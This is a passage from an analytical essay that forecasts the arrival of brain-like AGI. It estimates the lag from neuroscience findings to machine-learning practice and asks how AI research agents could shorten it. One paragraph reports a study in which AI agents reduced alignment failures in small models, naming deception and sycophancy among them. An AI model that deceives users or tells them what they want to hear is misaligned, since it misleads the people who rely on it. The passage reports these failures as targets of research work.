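$I$ may also have already passed. Some researchers think current networks have captured much of what the cortex does, and language models predict activity in the brain's language areas well. Different algorithms could produce similar activity, so this match is only suggestive. If engineers extended a language model until its algorithms resembled the brain's, the result would count as brain-like AGI, and no lag from a neuroscience finding would apply.

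One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within 5 or 10 years if language models stall. Another replied that researchers can now do many training runs on the scale of a human lifetime, which they never could before. But this second reader thought such reasons alone could justify at most about a 25 per cent chance within ten years.

### Predicting a whole system from the history of its parts

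One problem with forecasting from past lags is that there are few cases, and most were recorded because they are well-known successes. It is often doubtful that the neuroscience influenced the machine learning, and in the case of dopamine the algorithm came before the finding, so there was no lag to measure.

The lags for the threshold unit, rectification and the visual hierarchy also all end with AlexNet in 2012. Applying a 50-year lag to a finding from 2030, which would put its adoption in 2080, makes sense only if something delays it for as long as slow computers and scarce data delayed the earlier findings.

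Fast hardware does not guarantee a short lag either. Hardware at least as good as AlexNet's has been available for 14 years, yet none of the five unadopted findings has become standard. Most of them seem to be unnecessary in software or too poorly understood to copy. If the principles of the cortex turn out to be as hard to understand as neuromodulation, fast hardware will do little to shorten the lag.

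The past cases are also an imperfect guide because they concern components, while brain-like AGI is a whole system. If it needs several new components, its date depends on the slowest. Suppose a component is equally likely to take 5, 25 or 45 years, for an average of 25. A system that needs five such components, with independent lags, takes about 42 years on average, because there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one takes 45. If the lags have a common cause, however, they can all end together, as three of the past lags did in 2012, and the number of components matters much less.

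On the other hand, engineers could ignore dendrites because ordinary layers worked about as well. A system that could do any intellectual work would attract far more effort than a slightly different layer, so less time should pass between a convincing demonstration and wide use. Past lags for individual components would then overstate this delay, and they wouldn't help predict when someone could give the demonstration.

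### What AI research agents could speed up

None of the past transfers had help from AI agents, which can now do a growing share of research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

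At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year. Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years for the final stretch is about 60,000 working hours, or 11 doublings from 27 hours. The trend would reach 60,000 hours in early 2030. This is a long extrapolation, and a horizon that long may not be necessary, since a team of agents can divide a large project into smaller tasks.

Agents can also come up with methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified these failures, and the agents could measure whether a change helped.

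Turning a published algorithm into fast, reliable software is mostly work of this kind, so agents should shorten $E$ considerably. If engineering would otherwise take four years of programming and small experiments plus two years of large training runs, and agents sped up only the first part tenfold, $E$ would fall from 6 years to 2.4. That would shorten the total wait a great deal if the ideas were ready now, but if they were still 20 years away, the wait would fall only from 26 years to 22.4.

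Whether agents could also bring $I$ forward depends on what is missing. If the necessary evidence is already published, they could search it far faster than people. The varied responses of dopamine neurons were in a footnote for 17 years before anyone explained them, and a program that compared old recordings with new algorithms might have found the match sooner. Agents could also build working versions of the many theories of the cortex. Byrnes points out that a simulation based on a correct and complete theory could do what the cortex does, which gives agents a result to aim for. Partial theories are harder to judge, since a simulation may fail because the theory is wrong or because one other piece is missing.

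New experiments on brains would still be slow. Agents could choose better experiments, help design instruments and analyse recordings overnight, but animals would still need time to grow, recover from surgery and learn. In the study by Burke and colleagues, the mice trained for about an hour a day, and faster software would not have changed how many days they needed. Experiments on people also require volunteers, medical supervision and ethical approval. If the missing finding required ten years to develop a recording method and then five years of animal experiments, brain-like AGI that depended on it could not arrive before 2041, even if agents did all the engineering in a day.
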